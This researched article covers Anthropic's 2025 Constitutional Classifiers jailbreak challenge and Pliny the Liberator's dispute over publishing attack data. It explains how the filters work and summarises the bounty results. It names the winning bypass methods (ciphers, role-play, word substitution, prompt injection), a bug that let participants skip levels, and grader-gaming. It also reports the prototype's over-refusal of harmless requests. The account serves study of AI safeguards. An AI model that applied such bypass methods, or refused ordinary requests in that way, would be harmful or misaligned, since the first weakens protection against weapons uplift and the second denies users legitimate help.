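# Pliny the Liberator and Anthropic's 2025 Constitutional Classifiers jailbreak challenge

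## The classifiers, the challenge and the man who refused it

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break Constitutional Classifiers, a filter it had built to stop its Claude AI models from giving out information about chemical weapons. A pseudonymous hacker, Pliny the Liberator, reached the final screen through a software bug. He then refused to start again unless Anthropic published the data it was collecting from participants' attacks. Anthropic added cash prizes but did not release the data, and he did not rejoin the contest. He later discussed the dispute in *Jailbreaking AGI*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast.

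### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give answers its safeguards should block. For instance, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons, and people look for wordings that get round this training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the challenge, mentions very long prompts and unusual capitalisation among the known methods. Researchers had described such attacks more than ten years earlier, and the company knew of no deep-learning model in commercial use that fully withstood them. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) still says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

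A universal jailbreak is a single attack strategy that draws detailed answers to all, or nearly all, of a set of forbidden questions. Anthropic cared most about this kind, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the company's technical paper on the method, explains why. The paper's concern is a person without scientific training who wants to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such a person cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so the model's answers have to be reliable. They also have to be specific, because general knowledge is not enough to get a novice through a technical procedure. And because the work has many stages, the novice would need help with nearly all of them, which a jailbreak that works on only a few questions would not provide.

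Sharma and colleagues estimate this roughly by modeling a process with N steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer from the model and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. On a generous reading, the best attacker in their tests got full detail 60% of the time and half detail otherwise, for an average success rate of 77% per step. The difference compounds, so over fifty steps, multiplying these averages makes success about 36,000 times less likely than with full detail every time. The median reduction in the paper's own simulation is about 100,000 times. They call the model illustrative, and it leaves out the important possibility that a real novice who gets a bad answer will notice that the step failed and ask again.

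Anthropic had also committed, in its own Responsible Scaling Policy, to deploy more capable models only if safeguards reduced the risks to an acceptable level. A universal jailbreak would defeat those safeguards. Anthropic said it hoped the classifiers would let it release models that had crossed the policy's capability threshold for weapons of this kind.

Willison (2025) was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted as success. He argued in *Constitutional Classifiers*, posted on his software blog on the day of the launch, that an attack that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The compounding argument resolves this concern only where the process is long. Where one or two good answers would be enough to do harm, an attacker needs only a partial jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledged in a later report on its safeguards that its protection is weaker against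 threats that need only a little guidance from a model.

### How the classifiers work

A classifier here is a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless. Anthropic used one to screen Claude's inputs and another to screen its outputs, and left Claude itself unchanged.

The process starts with a constitution, the company's name for a document in ordinary English that lists the kinds of content to block and to allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, along with ways round export controls and supplier checks. The permitted list is longer and includes school chemistry, cooking, the composition of cleaning products and gardening advice. It also includes requests that are harmful in some unrelated way, such as for help forging an identity document, because this filter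 is meant to detect only chemical weapons content. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers without the examples generated from the permitted list, robustness fell by more than 40%, apparently because the classifiers learned a less clear boundary between forbidden and permitted content.

Anthropic generated its training data from the constitution. A version of Claude without the usual training to refuse produced questions in every category and then answered them, and another model removed any refusals. The researchers then created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They added harmless material from contractors so that the classifiers would also learn what normal use looks like. If a new kind of attack or danger appears, the company can amend the constitution and generate new examples without collecting real ones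 by hand.

The input filter is a language model fine-tuned on this data. It takes in everything the user has sent and classifies it as harmful or not harmful. It also blocks attempts to agree a code with Claude, whatever the code is for, because the output filter receives Claude's answer without the conversation that led to it and could not recognise a dangerous answer written in that code.

Filtering the output is harder because chatbots show their answers as they generate them, and the filter can't wait for the full text without delaying the answer. It therefore makes a new estimate at every token (a word or a fragment of one). After k tokens, it estimates p(y = 1 | t₁ … tₖ), the probability that the complete answer will count as harmful given the part so far. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the answer stops there, even mid-sentence.

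Once the output filter stops an answer, the answer stays stopped, so the filter's decision depends on the highest estimate reached so far. Training on that running maximum from the start is unstable because only the highest-scoring token provides a learning signal. The researchers therefore began by scoring every position separately and shifted gradually to the running maximum, completing the change three-quarters of the way through training.

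The filter might stop an answer only after harmful information has appeared. Sharma and colleagues tested a later version of the system for this by cutting off each blocked answer where the filter would have halted it. Harmful information had already appeared in 1.17% of the attacks.

### The prototype and the demo system

Anthropic built two versions of the classifiers before the public challenge, and the evidence for one does not transfer automatically to the other.

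The first was a prototype that covered all four classes of weapon and guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2024 Anthropic hired outsiders for red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It ran the test through the security company HackerOne as a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting weaknesses. About 800 people applied and 405 received invitations. The researchers counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. Over two months, the participants tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Each report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions the model answered.

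Anthropic's headline figure of more than 3,000 hours of effort is close to the bottom of the paper's range. The mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. These estimates rely on participants' self-reported hours, so they may be too high.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. When the researchers required the full detail of an unguarded model, no report did so on more than five questions, and no participant did so on more than six across all their reports. The company still paid $95,000 for partial successes.

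One report that had looked like a complete success relied on a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Many of the other strong reports owed their scores more to the grading than to any hole in the filters. Participants had reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or drawn out very long answers that collected points through volume. Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the scoring was weaker than the safeguard. That is plausible, but it also means the scores are only a rough measure of dangerous help, and may overstate or understate it.

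The prototype's main fault was over-refusal, meaning that it blocked harmless requests. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. No company could sell a product like that, and a filter that blocks nearly half of all requests would stop many attacks even if it couldn't tell them from harmless ones.

So Anthropic built a second version, the demo system, which covered only chemical weapons and which the public would attack in February. The researchers wrote a much longer list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and based the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet they guarded. They tested the system with 10,000 synthetic attacks, made by combining known jailbreaks, tricks from their own red teaming and transformations of the text. An attack counted as successful if, among other conditions,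 the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics an unguarded model would cover. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

The drawbacks were far smaller this time. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant, and running the system took 23.7% more computing power. But a working chemist would have noticed the classifiers much more than most people did, because they wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, compared with 1.5% of those in an easier exam set.

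At the end of January 2025, Anthropic had one system that had withstood months of human attack but was unusable, and a usable one that had faced only automated attacks. Automated attacks are a weaker test in one respect, because a determined person studies what the filter blocked and comes back with something better, which a script does not do.

### The challenge as first announced

The public demonstration was a way to fill that gap. Anthropic opened it to anyone on 3 February 2025, the day it published the results above, and set it to run until 10 February. It had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and VentureBeat reported on the first day that the aim was to beat all eight with one jailbreak. Claude graded each answer automatically, comparing it with one from an unguarded model to decide whether it was detailed enough to pass.

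The first question was about precautions and protective equipment for handling a nerve agent. Willison had never heard of the substance, so he put the question to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on the company's public chat site. R1 gave a confident answer with a disclaimer at the end.

Anthropic offered no prize at launch. According to the change log on its post, it first offered money on 5 February, two days later. The company asked participants to report successful jailbreaks through a feedback form and to follow its responsible disclosure policy. Responsible disclosure means telling the maker about a weakness privately and allowing time for a fix before publishing it. Anthropic said it would use the additional data from the demonstration to strengthen the method before putting it into its products.

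### Pliny the Liberator

These terms suited Pliny badly because he was known for publishing his jailbreaks. He keeps his real name private, and his account on the social network X is named after Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist who sailed towards the eruption of Vesuvius. VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that he publicly posted a working jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-4o about four hours after the model's release. He had also posted jailbreaks for models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. He collects his prompts in a public repository called L1B3RT4S and founded an online community where jailbreakers trade methods.

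Part of his motive is personal. He told the interviewer that he intensely dislikes hearing that he can't do something, and that a new jailbreak feels like a victory over the other side's resources and researchers. He also called guardrails and content filters "relatively fruitless endeavors" and regarded public jailbreaking as a service to the companies, since it exposes faults before they get out of hand. Some of his income at the time came from contract work that included red teaming, so he did not object in principle to helping companies for money.

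In that interview, given before Anthropic's February 2025 challenge, he said the hardest systems to break were those that restrict the form of the input and those with strict content filters that wipe the whole conversation. Anthropic's classifiers belong to the same broad family, since they are separate checks around a model and do not rely on the model itself to refuse.

Sharma and colleagues cite Pliny's "God-Mode" attack on the second page of their paper as an example of a universal jailbreak, alongside the older "Do Anything Now". They note that "God-Mode" did not appear among the successful attacks on the prototype. But it was a public template by then, and Anthropic's researchers had trained the classifiers on known styles of jailbreak, so its absence is weak evidence about what Pliny could have devised against a new target.

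## The dispute over pay and published data

Pliny entered Anthropic's challenge on the first day and made some progress before he stopped. Short accounts usually say that he turned it down. The show notes to his Latent Space podcast episode make this mistake, and they also misname the contest after Constitutional AI, an older Anthropic training method.

### From the bug to the prizes

Pliny gave his fullest account to Latent Space in December 2025, ten months later. He said people on X had called on him to try the challenge. He started with his old "God-Mode" template, reworked because Anthropic had trained heavily against the original, and passed about four of the eight levels. Then the page stopped showing new questions. He resubmitted the same answer, and the automated grader accepted it. He kept pressing the button until he reached the closing message, then posted a video on X and explained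 what had happened.

VentureBeat reported on launch day that a bug in the interface had let several participants, including Pliny, move up through the levels without jailbreaking the model, and that nobody had yet broken the system by Anthropic's definition. The figure of four levels comes from Pliny alone. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that week in *AI #102* (2025), an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, that Pliny had beaten a few questions very quickly.

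According to Pliny, Anthropic announced that it had fixed the bug, checked its servers and found no winner, and it invited everyone to keep trying. He had to start again at level one. Mowshowitz thought that using the bug to get through counted "in many ways", though it did not test what the challenge was meant to test. Anthropic had the stronger argument here. The bug only moved a participant up the scoreboard and produced no new answers, which are what someone seeking help with a weapon would want.

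Pliny had little interest in finding another universal jailbreak from scratch. He says he asked what was in it for him, and whether Anthropic would open-source the data it was "farming from the community for free". Open-sourcing it would mean publishing the participants' attack attempts and the model's replies.

Pliny also argued with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, though the podcast conveys little of what Leike told him. One of the hosts remembered the exchange as "a bit of a goalpost moving", because Leike wanted the same jailbreak to work on all eight levels. That had been the aim since launch day, so the charge does not hold up. According to Mowshowitz's summary at the time, Leike reasoned that most people would give up if they had to devise a separate jailbreak for every question. Pliny's own objection was better. He said it was unclear what "one jailbreak" meant when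 the questions changed from level to level and the attacks ran over several turns of conversation.

On 5 February Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The smaller prize was for something easier than the original goal. Pliny says he had expected a bounty and had decided to refuse it unless the company published the data. Anthropic did not publish it, and he "sat out" the contest while others competed for the prizes.

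Pliny set this condition at the time. Mowshowitz reported that week that Pliny was offering to do the breaks on a live stream if Anthropic would open-source everything, and added that he could not see Anthropic agreeing. Mowshowitz's account and Pliny's differ slightly on the order of events. Mowshowitz says Pliny didn't restart because there was no reward, and mentions the data only after the prizes. Pliny later said he raised the data before any money was on offer. A sceptic could conclude that Pliny made a second demand once Anthropic had met the first, but his dealings with another contest, described below, count against that reading.

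### Pliny's case for publishing

His complaint about pay was strongest in the first two days. The data would help improve a commercial product, and Anthropic was asking the public to work for nothing only months after paying outsiders for the same kind of work on the prototype. Mowshowitz would have offered cash from the start, though he thought the bragging rights could be remarkably valuable, particularly because Anthropic was hiring in the field.

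The prizes addressed only part of the complaint, because they went to whoever finished first. Participants in the earlier bounty could earn something for getting answers to only some of the questions, but someone who stopped at level seven of this challenge would get nothing. Anthropic eventually paid $55,000 to four winners, one of them a team, which left 335 of the 339 jailbreakers it counted without pay. That is about $15 an hour for the 3,700 hours of effort that Anthropic estimated. The same calculation for the 2024 bounty, using the mean estimate of hours, gives about $20. By these rough figures, neither programme paid well on average for skilled security work.

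By December 2025, however, Pliny was saying that getting rich had never been the goal and that contributors deserved at the very least to see the results of their collective work. He also argued that no company employs enough researchers to explore every way to prompt a model, so companies depend on outsiders, who learn faster when they can read each other's attempts. He blamed the slow progress on a "severe lack of collaboration and sharing" across the safety field.

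Some evidence suggests that defenders use such material. John V, who appeared with Pliny on Latent Space, said that several AI security start-ups scrape the online community Pliny founded and build their filters from what they find. He is an interested party, but Anthropic also trained its classifiers partly on examples rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, many of which were known because people like Pliny had published them. Pliny's best argument was that Anthropic had benefited from these published attacks and should contribute something in return. That argument does not depend on whether anyone was paid.

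Pliny did not want the data only for defenders. He said it was valuable because it would advance prompting and give ordinary people better tools for exploring models. He thinks most restrictions on models do little for safety, so he welcomes that use, but a company trying to keep one narrow body of knowledge out of reach would object to some of it.

Pliny set the same condition when HackAPrompt, a competition in attacking language models, ran a track with him. He told Latent Space that his only requirement was publication of the dataset, and that the organisers did publish a large one. So another organiser could accept the terms Anthropic did not, and Pliny was not inventing a principle to get out of one contest. HackAPrompt is weaker evidence about what Anthropic should have done, because the risk of publishing attacks depends on what the target was guarding.

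Pliny's associates do not treat the principle as absolute either. The show notes describe BT6, the hacker collective he leads with John V, as uninterested in work whose data it cannot open-source. But in the interview, John V said the group accepts a contract that forbids publication if it would otherwise have no access to the company's newest technology: "we're open source up until we can't be". Pliny had less reason to accept such terms in February 2025, because the model behind the classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was already on general sale.

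Some who stayed away wanted more disclosure, but Janus, another pseudonymous figure known for probing language models, declined for nearly the opposite reason. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted, Janus was unwilling to share his or her kind of jailbreaks with Anthropic unless there was far more trust between them. Publishing the data would not have attracted a participant like that, and might have put them off further.

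### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic gave no reason for keeping the data private, either in its post about the challenge or in its disclosure policy. The argument for its decision has to be inferred from what it did write.

Anthropic said the challenge served "an important safety purpose", testing the system under real conditions beyond those in its paper. When the contest ended, it thanked participants for "invaluable data". HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same purpose, testing and validating the classifiers. These statements explain why Anthropic wanted the data but have no bearing on who else should have it.

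Dated versions of Anthropic's disclosure policy are available on HackerOne (Anthropic, 2026). The first, from August 2024, barred researchers from discussing any weakness without Anthropic's consent, even one it had already fixed. The version in force during the challenge, dated 25 October 2024, required "prior written approval" before a researcher told anyone else that a weakness existed, and it set no deadline for Anthropic to give that approval. This was a large concession to ask of Pliny, who was known for posting jailbreaks within hours of a model's release.

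It is less clear how far the rule bound participants in the challenge. The same document excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from its formal scope and gave an email address for reporting jailbreaks instead. Anthropic had in effect pointed participants to rules written for ordinary software flaws. The prize also had its own conditions on HackerOne.

On 14 February 2025, four days after the challenge closed, Anthropic replaced the policy. In the new version, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish what they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. Researchers still have to wait for written notice from Anthropic before they publish, so the policy changed more in tone than in practice. Nothing in the text links the change to the dispute. In October 2025, Anthropic added a clause under which anyone who submits a report gives the company full rights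 to use it to fix the weakness, including by sharing details with third parties.

These rules govern what researchers may reveal about their own discoveries. They don't require Anthropic to publish the data it collects or prevent it from doing so. Participants could in principle have written up their own attacks after coordinating with the company, but only Anthropic could release the whole collection, which is what Pliny wanted.

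Anthropic very likely refused to publish the data because it was hazardous, though this is an inference. The data included attacks that worked, or nearly worked, against a filter the company intended to deploy, along with the answers those attacks drew out. Since the grader passed only detailed answers, every pass by a real jailbreak produced a usable reply to a question about chemical weapons. Publishing those replies would have released the information the classifiers were meant to block. Anthropic may also have had more ordinary reasons, such as participants' privacy or the staff time needed to check more than 300,000 chat interactions.

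### Would a partial or delayed release have worked?

Pliny's position in December 2025 left room for a compromise. He told Latent Space that publication "can be on delay", and he accepted that a company might withhold a dataset from a direct enemy. He might not have accepted a compromise in February, when, by Mowshowitz's account, he was asking for everything.

Publishing after a delay works much better for the attacks than for the model's answers. Once Anthropic has retrained its classifiers against an attack, publishing it does the company less harm, and other developers can learn from it. Information about making a nerve agent stays dangerous even after the retraining, so the answers would have had to stay private permanently.

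Even with the answers removed, someone would have had to check the prompts before release. One of the four people who cleared all eight levels did so partly by feeding pieces of an answer into the prompt, and releasing the prompts unchecked would have published those pieces too. Attacks can also work on more than one company's models. In its revised policy, Anthropic asks researchers who find a weakness shared by several AI services to report it to each of them. A delay long enough for Anthropic to repair Claude might therefore have been too short for other companies to repair their models.

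Anthropic already follows the pattern of private warning, time for repair and then publication for the software flaws that Claude finds in other people's code, as its *About this dashboard* (2026) sets out. It also relaxed the secrecy around Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use its Mythos model to look for security flaws. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, the partners may now pass findings to regulators, maintainers of open-source software and the press, within the norms of responsible disclosure. The parallel with jailbreaks is imperfect, because a good patch closes a software flaw, whereas retraining a filter makes an attack less likely to succeed and may leave close variants of it working.

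Anthropic has argued for a narrower kind of sharing for jailbreaks. Its *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a process through which model developers tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. This would get attack data to many of the people best placed to use it for defence, but it would not have satisfied Pliny, who argued that the people who had done the work should see the data.

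The most workable compromise would have been to release a reviewed set of prompts some months later, with the chemical weapons answers removed and each prompt labeled to show whether the classifiers had stopped it. Outside researchers could have used this set to train and test their own filters. They could not have checked the grader's decisions without the answers, but Anthropic could have let a few vetted people check them under supervision. Such a release would have met most of Pliny's stated aims and avoided the worst of the danger. It would also have required a good deal of careful work and carried some remaining risk, while largely benefiting others. That may be reason enough for a company not to volunteer the data, but it did not make publication impossible, and Anthropic never publicly claimed that it did.

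### What the later bounties offered

Anthropic offered more money and admitted fewer people in its next test of the classifiers, in May 2025. Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an updated, unreleased system running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company said it required invitations so that it could give timely feedback. It invited participants in the 2024 bounty first, and others could apply. The programme ended on 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic moved the participants to another invite-only programme to attack the classifiers on its new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic did not promise in either announcement to publish the results or the data.

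At the same time, Anthropic began accepting reports from anyone who came across a universal jailbreak on social media or a public forum, provided that it drew out information about biological threats. The form for these reports, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, does not mention a reward. The public bug bounty that Anthropic was running by May 2026 pays for flaws in the company's code and infrastructure but excludes jailbreaks, which go to an email address. Paid work on the classifiers continues in separate programmes on HackerOne.

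Other companies have moved in the same direction. The News International's *Can you break ChatGPT?* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had doubled its top award to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, again in a private programme. Companies have therefore moved somewhat closer to Pliny's position on pay, but they have hardly moved on open data. Because they invite participants, they also have less need to bargain with a large group of jailbreakers.

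Pliny has since shown more caution about publishing. In July 2026 he said he had a technique that worked on all the leading models and was holding it back to allow for responsible disclosure. The claim about its reach is his own. If it is right, he was weighing the same danger that was a reason not to release Anthropic's data in full, and he chose to delay publication, which he had said on the podcast he could accept.

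## What the challenge results showed

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days of the challenge. Four entrants did so on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic published the results on 13 February 2025, reporting 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and an estimated 3,700 hours of effort.

### The four winning entries

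Valen Tagliabue finished first. The Decoder (2025) reported that Jan Leike announced the first full pass on 9 February and added that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later credited the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

Anthropic called Hunter Senft-Grupp's entry a borderline universal jailbreak because it passed the last question only when the prompt already contained parts of the answer, and because some other questions required substantial changes to the attack. Tagliabue and Andres Aldana also got all eight answers, but HackerOne says they used multiple individual jailbreaks. The most successful methods in the contest were ciphers and encodings, role-play, substituting harmless words for harmful ones, and prompt injection (planting instructions in the text a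 model processes).

Anthropic had announced $30,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for the first finisher and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. It also chose to pay Senft-Grupp and Aldana, though neither had won a prize under the rules, bringing the total to $55,000. Anthropic did not say how it divided the extra $25,000, but at least one of them must have received $12,500 or more, which is more than the prize for finishing first.

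### Who the 339 participants were

According to Anthropic, the average participant spent about 11 hours and 885 chats on the challenge, and 1.2% of the 339 entrants finished. But its chart of how many people passed each level also shows 339 for the first level, which would mean that nobody failed it.

According to a footnote, the numbers match because Anthropic left out everyone who had not passed at least one question. In all, 13,960 people tried the demo system, spending more than 10,000 hours on it and sending more than 800,000 chats. So only 2.4% of users got past the first level, and about one in 3,500 finished. The prize money works out to about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours, but no more than $5.50 an hour if everyone's time is counted.

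Anthropic said it filtered the figures to see how the system held up against people with jailbreaking experience. This makes some sense, since the people it left out averaged roughly half an hour each and many were probably just curious. But passing a question is a poor measure of experience, because it excludes experts who got stuck on the first level and includes beginners who got lucky. The first question was also mild enough that DeepSeek's R1 answered it without any jailbreak.

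The total number of hours is also uncertain. Leike had already quoted about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours on 9 February, before the contest ended. Either the last day added little, Anthropic did not update the totals, or the two sets of figures cover different groups of users.

### What should count as a break

Pliny had objected that "one jailbreak" meant little when the questions changed and the attacks ran over several turns. The published definitions give him some support. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a field, so the wording can change from one question to the next. HackerOne, which helped run the contest, wrote instead of "a single input". The contest required answers to all eight questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's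 paper on a later version of the filter, describes the original paper's threshold differently, as a simple majority of the questions.

Pliny was right that the line between one jailbreak and several was blurred, and Anthropic more or less conceded this with its "borderline" ruling. The distinction is still useful if it is based on how much new work and knowledge each new question requires. An attacker who has to put part of the answer into the prompt must already know that part, and the novice Anthropic was worried about would not. By that measure, Anthropic's ranking of the entries is reasonable, even if nobody can say how many changes turn one jailbreak into two. The vagueness mattered for who won the $20,000 but much less for safety, because all four entrants got all eight answers.

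Leike's reason for the rule was that most people would give up if every question needed its own jailbreak. Tagliabue and Aldana did not give up, and Tagliabue finished before anyone who used a universal method. But they were unusually capable and persistent, so Leike may still be right about most people.

Willison had the opposite worry, that the rule would hide partial successes, and it did hide some. Two more users passed level seven but failed at level eight. An all-or-nothing rule ranks them with the people who failed at level two, even though, by the grader's standard, the system had given them detailed answers to seven questions about chemical weapons.

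Anthropic replies that universal jailbreaks carry the most risk because building a weapon takes help at many stages. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about a model released that June, applies similar reasoning to cyberattacks. It distinguishes minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks, and rates the narrow harmful kind as typically low to moderate in severity because it limits what the attacker can do. In another statement from June 2026, Anthropic also wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks that are not universal. If any partial success counted as a failure, every system would fail and the test could not separate strong safeguards from weak ones.

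That is a good reason to measure universal jailbreaks, but not to measure only those. Anthropic has since moved towards Willison's position. Cunningham and colleagues count any attack that answers more than five of eight target questions as a "high-risk vulnerability". The two users who stopped at level eight might have met that standard if each had used a single attack throughout. In 2026 Anthropic also drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has four scores: breadth, how much capability the attacker gains, how easily the technique can be turned into a working attack, and how easily someone could find it. A narrow jailbreak can still receive a high rating if a single output is dangerous enough.

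Governments may also act on a jailbreak that isn't universal. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass minor and said that weaker models could do the same things, but it had to suspend the model for more than two weeks.

### The automated grader

The grader, a version of Claude, compared each answer with an unguarded model's. Participants got its verdict straight away and could submit again.

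Pliny told Latent Space that the grader was "very buggy", with "a lot of false positives and false negatives". He compared it to playing the arcade game skee-ball on a machine with a broken sensor. His evidence was his own experience on the first day, part of which is ambiguous. He passed the last four levels by resubmitting one answer. The grader may have wrongly accepted that answer for new questions, or the faulty page may have kept sending the grader the old question. Anthropic said the interface was at fault.

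The grader refused to give a verdict on about 1% of submissions, and on 10% of those for question four. Anthropic audited the grader and found that only about 1% of the refused answers to question four would have passed if graded by a model that does not refuse, with extra steps to decode disguised text. Across all the questions, running the grader again would have changed 0.26% of outcomes. Anthropic corrected these errors in its analysis and regraded the submissions of the two users who had stopped at level eight.

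This suggests that refusals kept few people from passing. It is very weak evidence about Pliny's complaint, because a grader that is too lenient or too strict will usually make the same mistakes on a second run. To check for those errors, people who know the chemistry would have to grade a sample of passed and failed answers and compare their results with the grader's. Anthropic reported no such comparison for the challenge.

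Studies that did compare automated graders with people found error rates much larger than 0.26%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six graders on two sets of answers that people had already judged. The best grader wrongly passed 5.8% of the failed answers in one set and 3.9% in the other. Another grader, which asks a model for a single overall verdict, did far worse on the second set, where people had judged more than a third of the answers it passed to be failures. Graders that broke the judgement into parts generally agreed better with people.

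Graders can also miss real jailbreaks. Those used for the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) agreed with human judgements on 89% of 600 examples and rarely counted a failed answer as a jailbreak, but they missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology. These rates don't carry over directly to Anthropic's grader, which had an unguarded answer to compare against. But they show why rerunning a grader can't replace checking it against human judgements.

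False passes make the filter look weaker than it was and may have added people to the 339, while false failures make it look stronger. If a grader independently missed a third of good answers, someone who submitted one good answer per level would pass all eight only about 4% of the time (0.67^8). Participants could resubmit, so false failures would mainly have wasted their time and led them to abandon some attacks that had worked. The four full passes are more reliable than the counts for the lower levels because Anthropic examined the winners' jailbreaks closely enough to classify them.

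Even a correct pass means only that an answer was about as detailed as an unguarded model's, not that the chemistry was right. Cunningham and colleagues later found that two attacks that disguise a model's output lowered Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% with one attack and 32% with the other. So some of the answers that passed in February 2025 may have been detailed but wrong.

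Anthropic already knew that attackers would exploit a grader, because the best reports on the prototype had mostly relied on doing so. In a follow-up test, Sharma and colleagues gave a random sample of the bounty prompts to a model with no safety training and no filter. Only about 16% drew an answer that passed. The researchers thought the figure was low because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. Much of what got through the prototype was therefore probably less useful to a weapon-maker than its score implied, and the same may be true of some passes in the public challenge.

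### Why both headlines were true

Anthropic could say that its classifiers had withstood thousands of hours of attack, and its critics could say that people broke them within a week, because the claims are about different systems. Anthropic's claim is about the prototype, which blocked too many harmless requests to be usable, and the critics' claim is about the demo system. In its 2026 retrospective, Anthropic mentions a bug bounty in which people found one universal jailbreak. This can confuse readers because it fits the public challenge but not the 2024 bounty, where nobody found any.

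Making the demo system usable may have weakened it, but finding one universal jailbreak there and none in the prototype is hardly evidence of that. People spent about 4,720 hours on the prototype and 3,700 on the demo system. If the two were equally hard to break per hour of effort, a single universal jailbreak found across both would have been in the demo system 44% of the time by chance. The conditions also differed. For most of the 2024 bounty, participants could revise a report only once after learning which answers had passed, whereas the public got a verdict on every attempt.

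Three more entrants got all eight answers from the demo system, which suggests that it was easier to beat. But Sharma and colleagues had found that classifiers built with the newer method stopped more of the old bounty attacks than the prototype did. They warned that this result might not be representative, because nobody had designed those attacks to beat the newer classifiers.

The challenge undermined one inference from the automated tests before launch. In those tests, no single transformation of the text had gotten the model to answer all ten questions, and Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the new classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks. Participants in the challenge then found a universal jailbreak during a week of public attacks.

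### Conditions that helped each side

Anthropic gave two reasons why the demo system was easier to break than a real product would be. The first was that the demo graded answers instantly, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked, which is slow and difficult. This argument is strong for novices, who cannot judge an answer by reading it, but weaker for people with training in chemistry, who could spot many bad answers without a grader.

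Anthropic's second reason was that it left the classifiers unchanged all week to give participants a fixed target. In a real product, it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the filter, investigate them and retrain the classifiers. It would have plenty of chances to notice someone who needed hundreds of attempts. But monitoring helps less once someone has a working jailbreak, because the jailbreak does not set off the filter, and anyone who gets it from its inventor can use it without making the failed attempts that monitoring could detect.

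Other conditions helped the defence. The contest lasted a week, and Anthropic offered no money for the first two days. All four full passes came near the end, so participants were probably still learning, and a longer contest would probably have produced more. The classifiers also had to recognise only one kind of dangerous content, while a product might have to cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons too without refusing many more harmless requests. The narrow topic also helped attackers somewhat, because they could work on the same eight questions all week.

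These conditions matter far more for interpreting the five days without a full pass than for interpreting the break itself. A single working universal jailbreak proves that the demo system was vulnerable to one. The five days show only that the participants had not yet succeeded, and some of the best-known jailbreakers, including Pliny and Janus, were not competing.

A later test suggests that their absence could have made a real difference. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in a paid programme found no jailbreak that got one of Anthropic's newer systems to answer every target question in detail. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

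## Whether such safeguards hold, and whether that makes anyone safer

Pliny and Anthropic agree that no filter can stop every attack, but they disagree about whether an imperfect filter is worth having. The answer depends partly on how hard the filter is to beat and partly on how much an attacker gains by beating it. A filter that is hard to beat may still add little safety if an attacker would gain little by getting past it.

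### What each side claims

Pliny told Latent Space that defenders are "fighting against infinity". Each new way of using a model gives attackers more to try, and he thinks they will keep the advantage as long as new uses keep appearing. He granted that companies sometimes lock down a particular area, but believes this makes their models less capable and creative. He also expects experienced attackers who meet a strong filter to "very quickly just switch models". When a host compared guardrails to airport pat-downs and brought up "security theater", Pliny accepted the comparison. He called blocking weapons information a good engineering exercise that helps with publicity and business customers but has very little to do with real-world safety.

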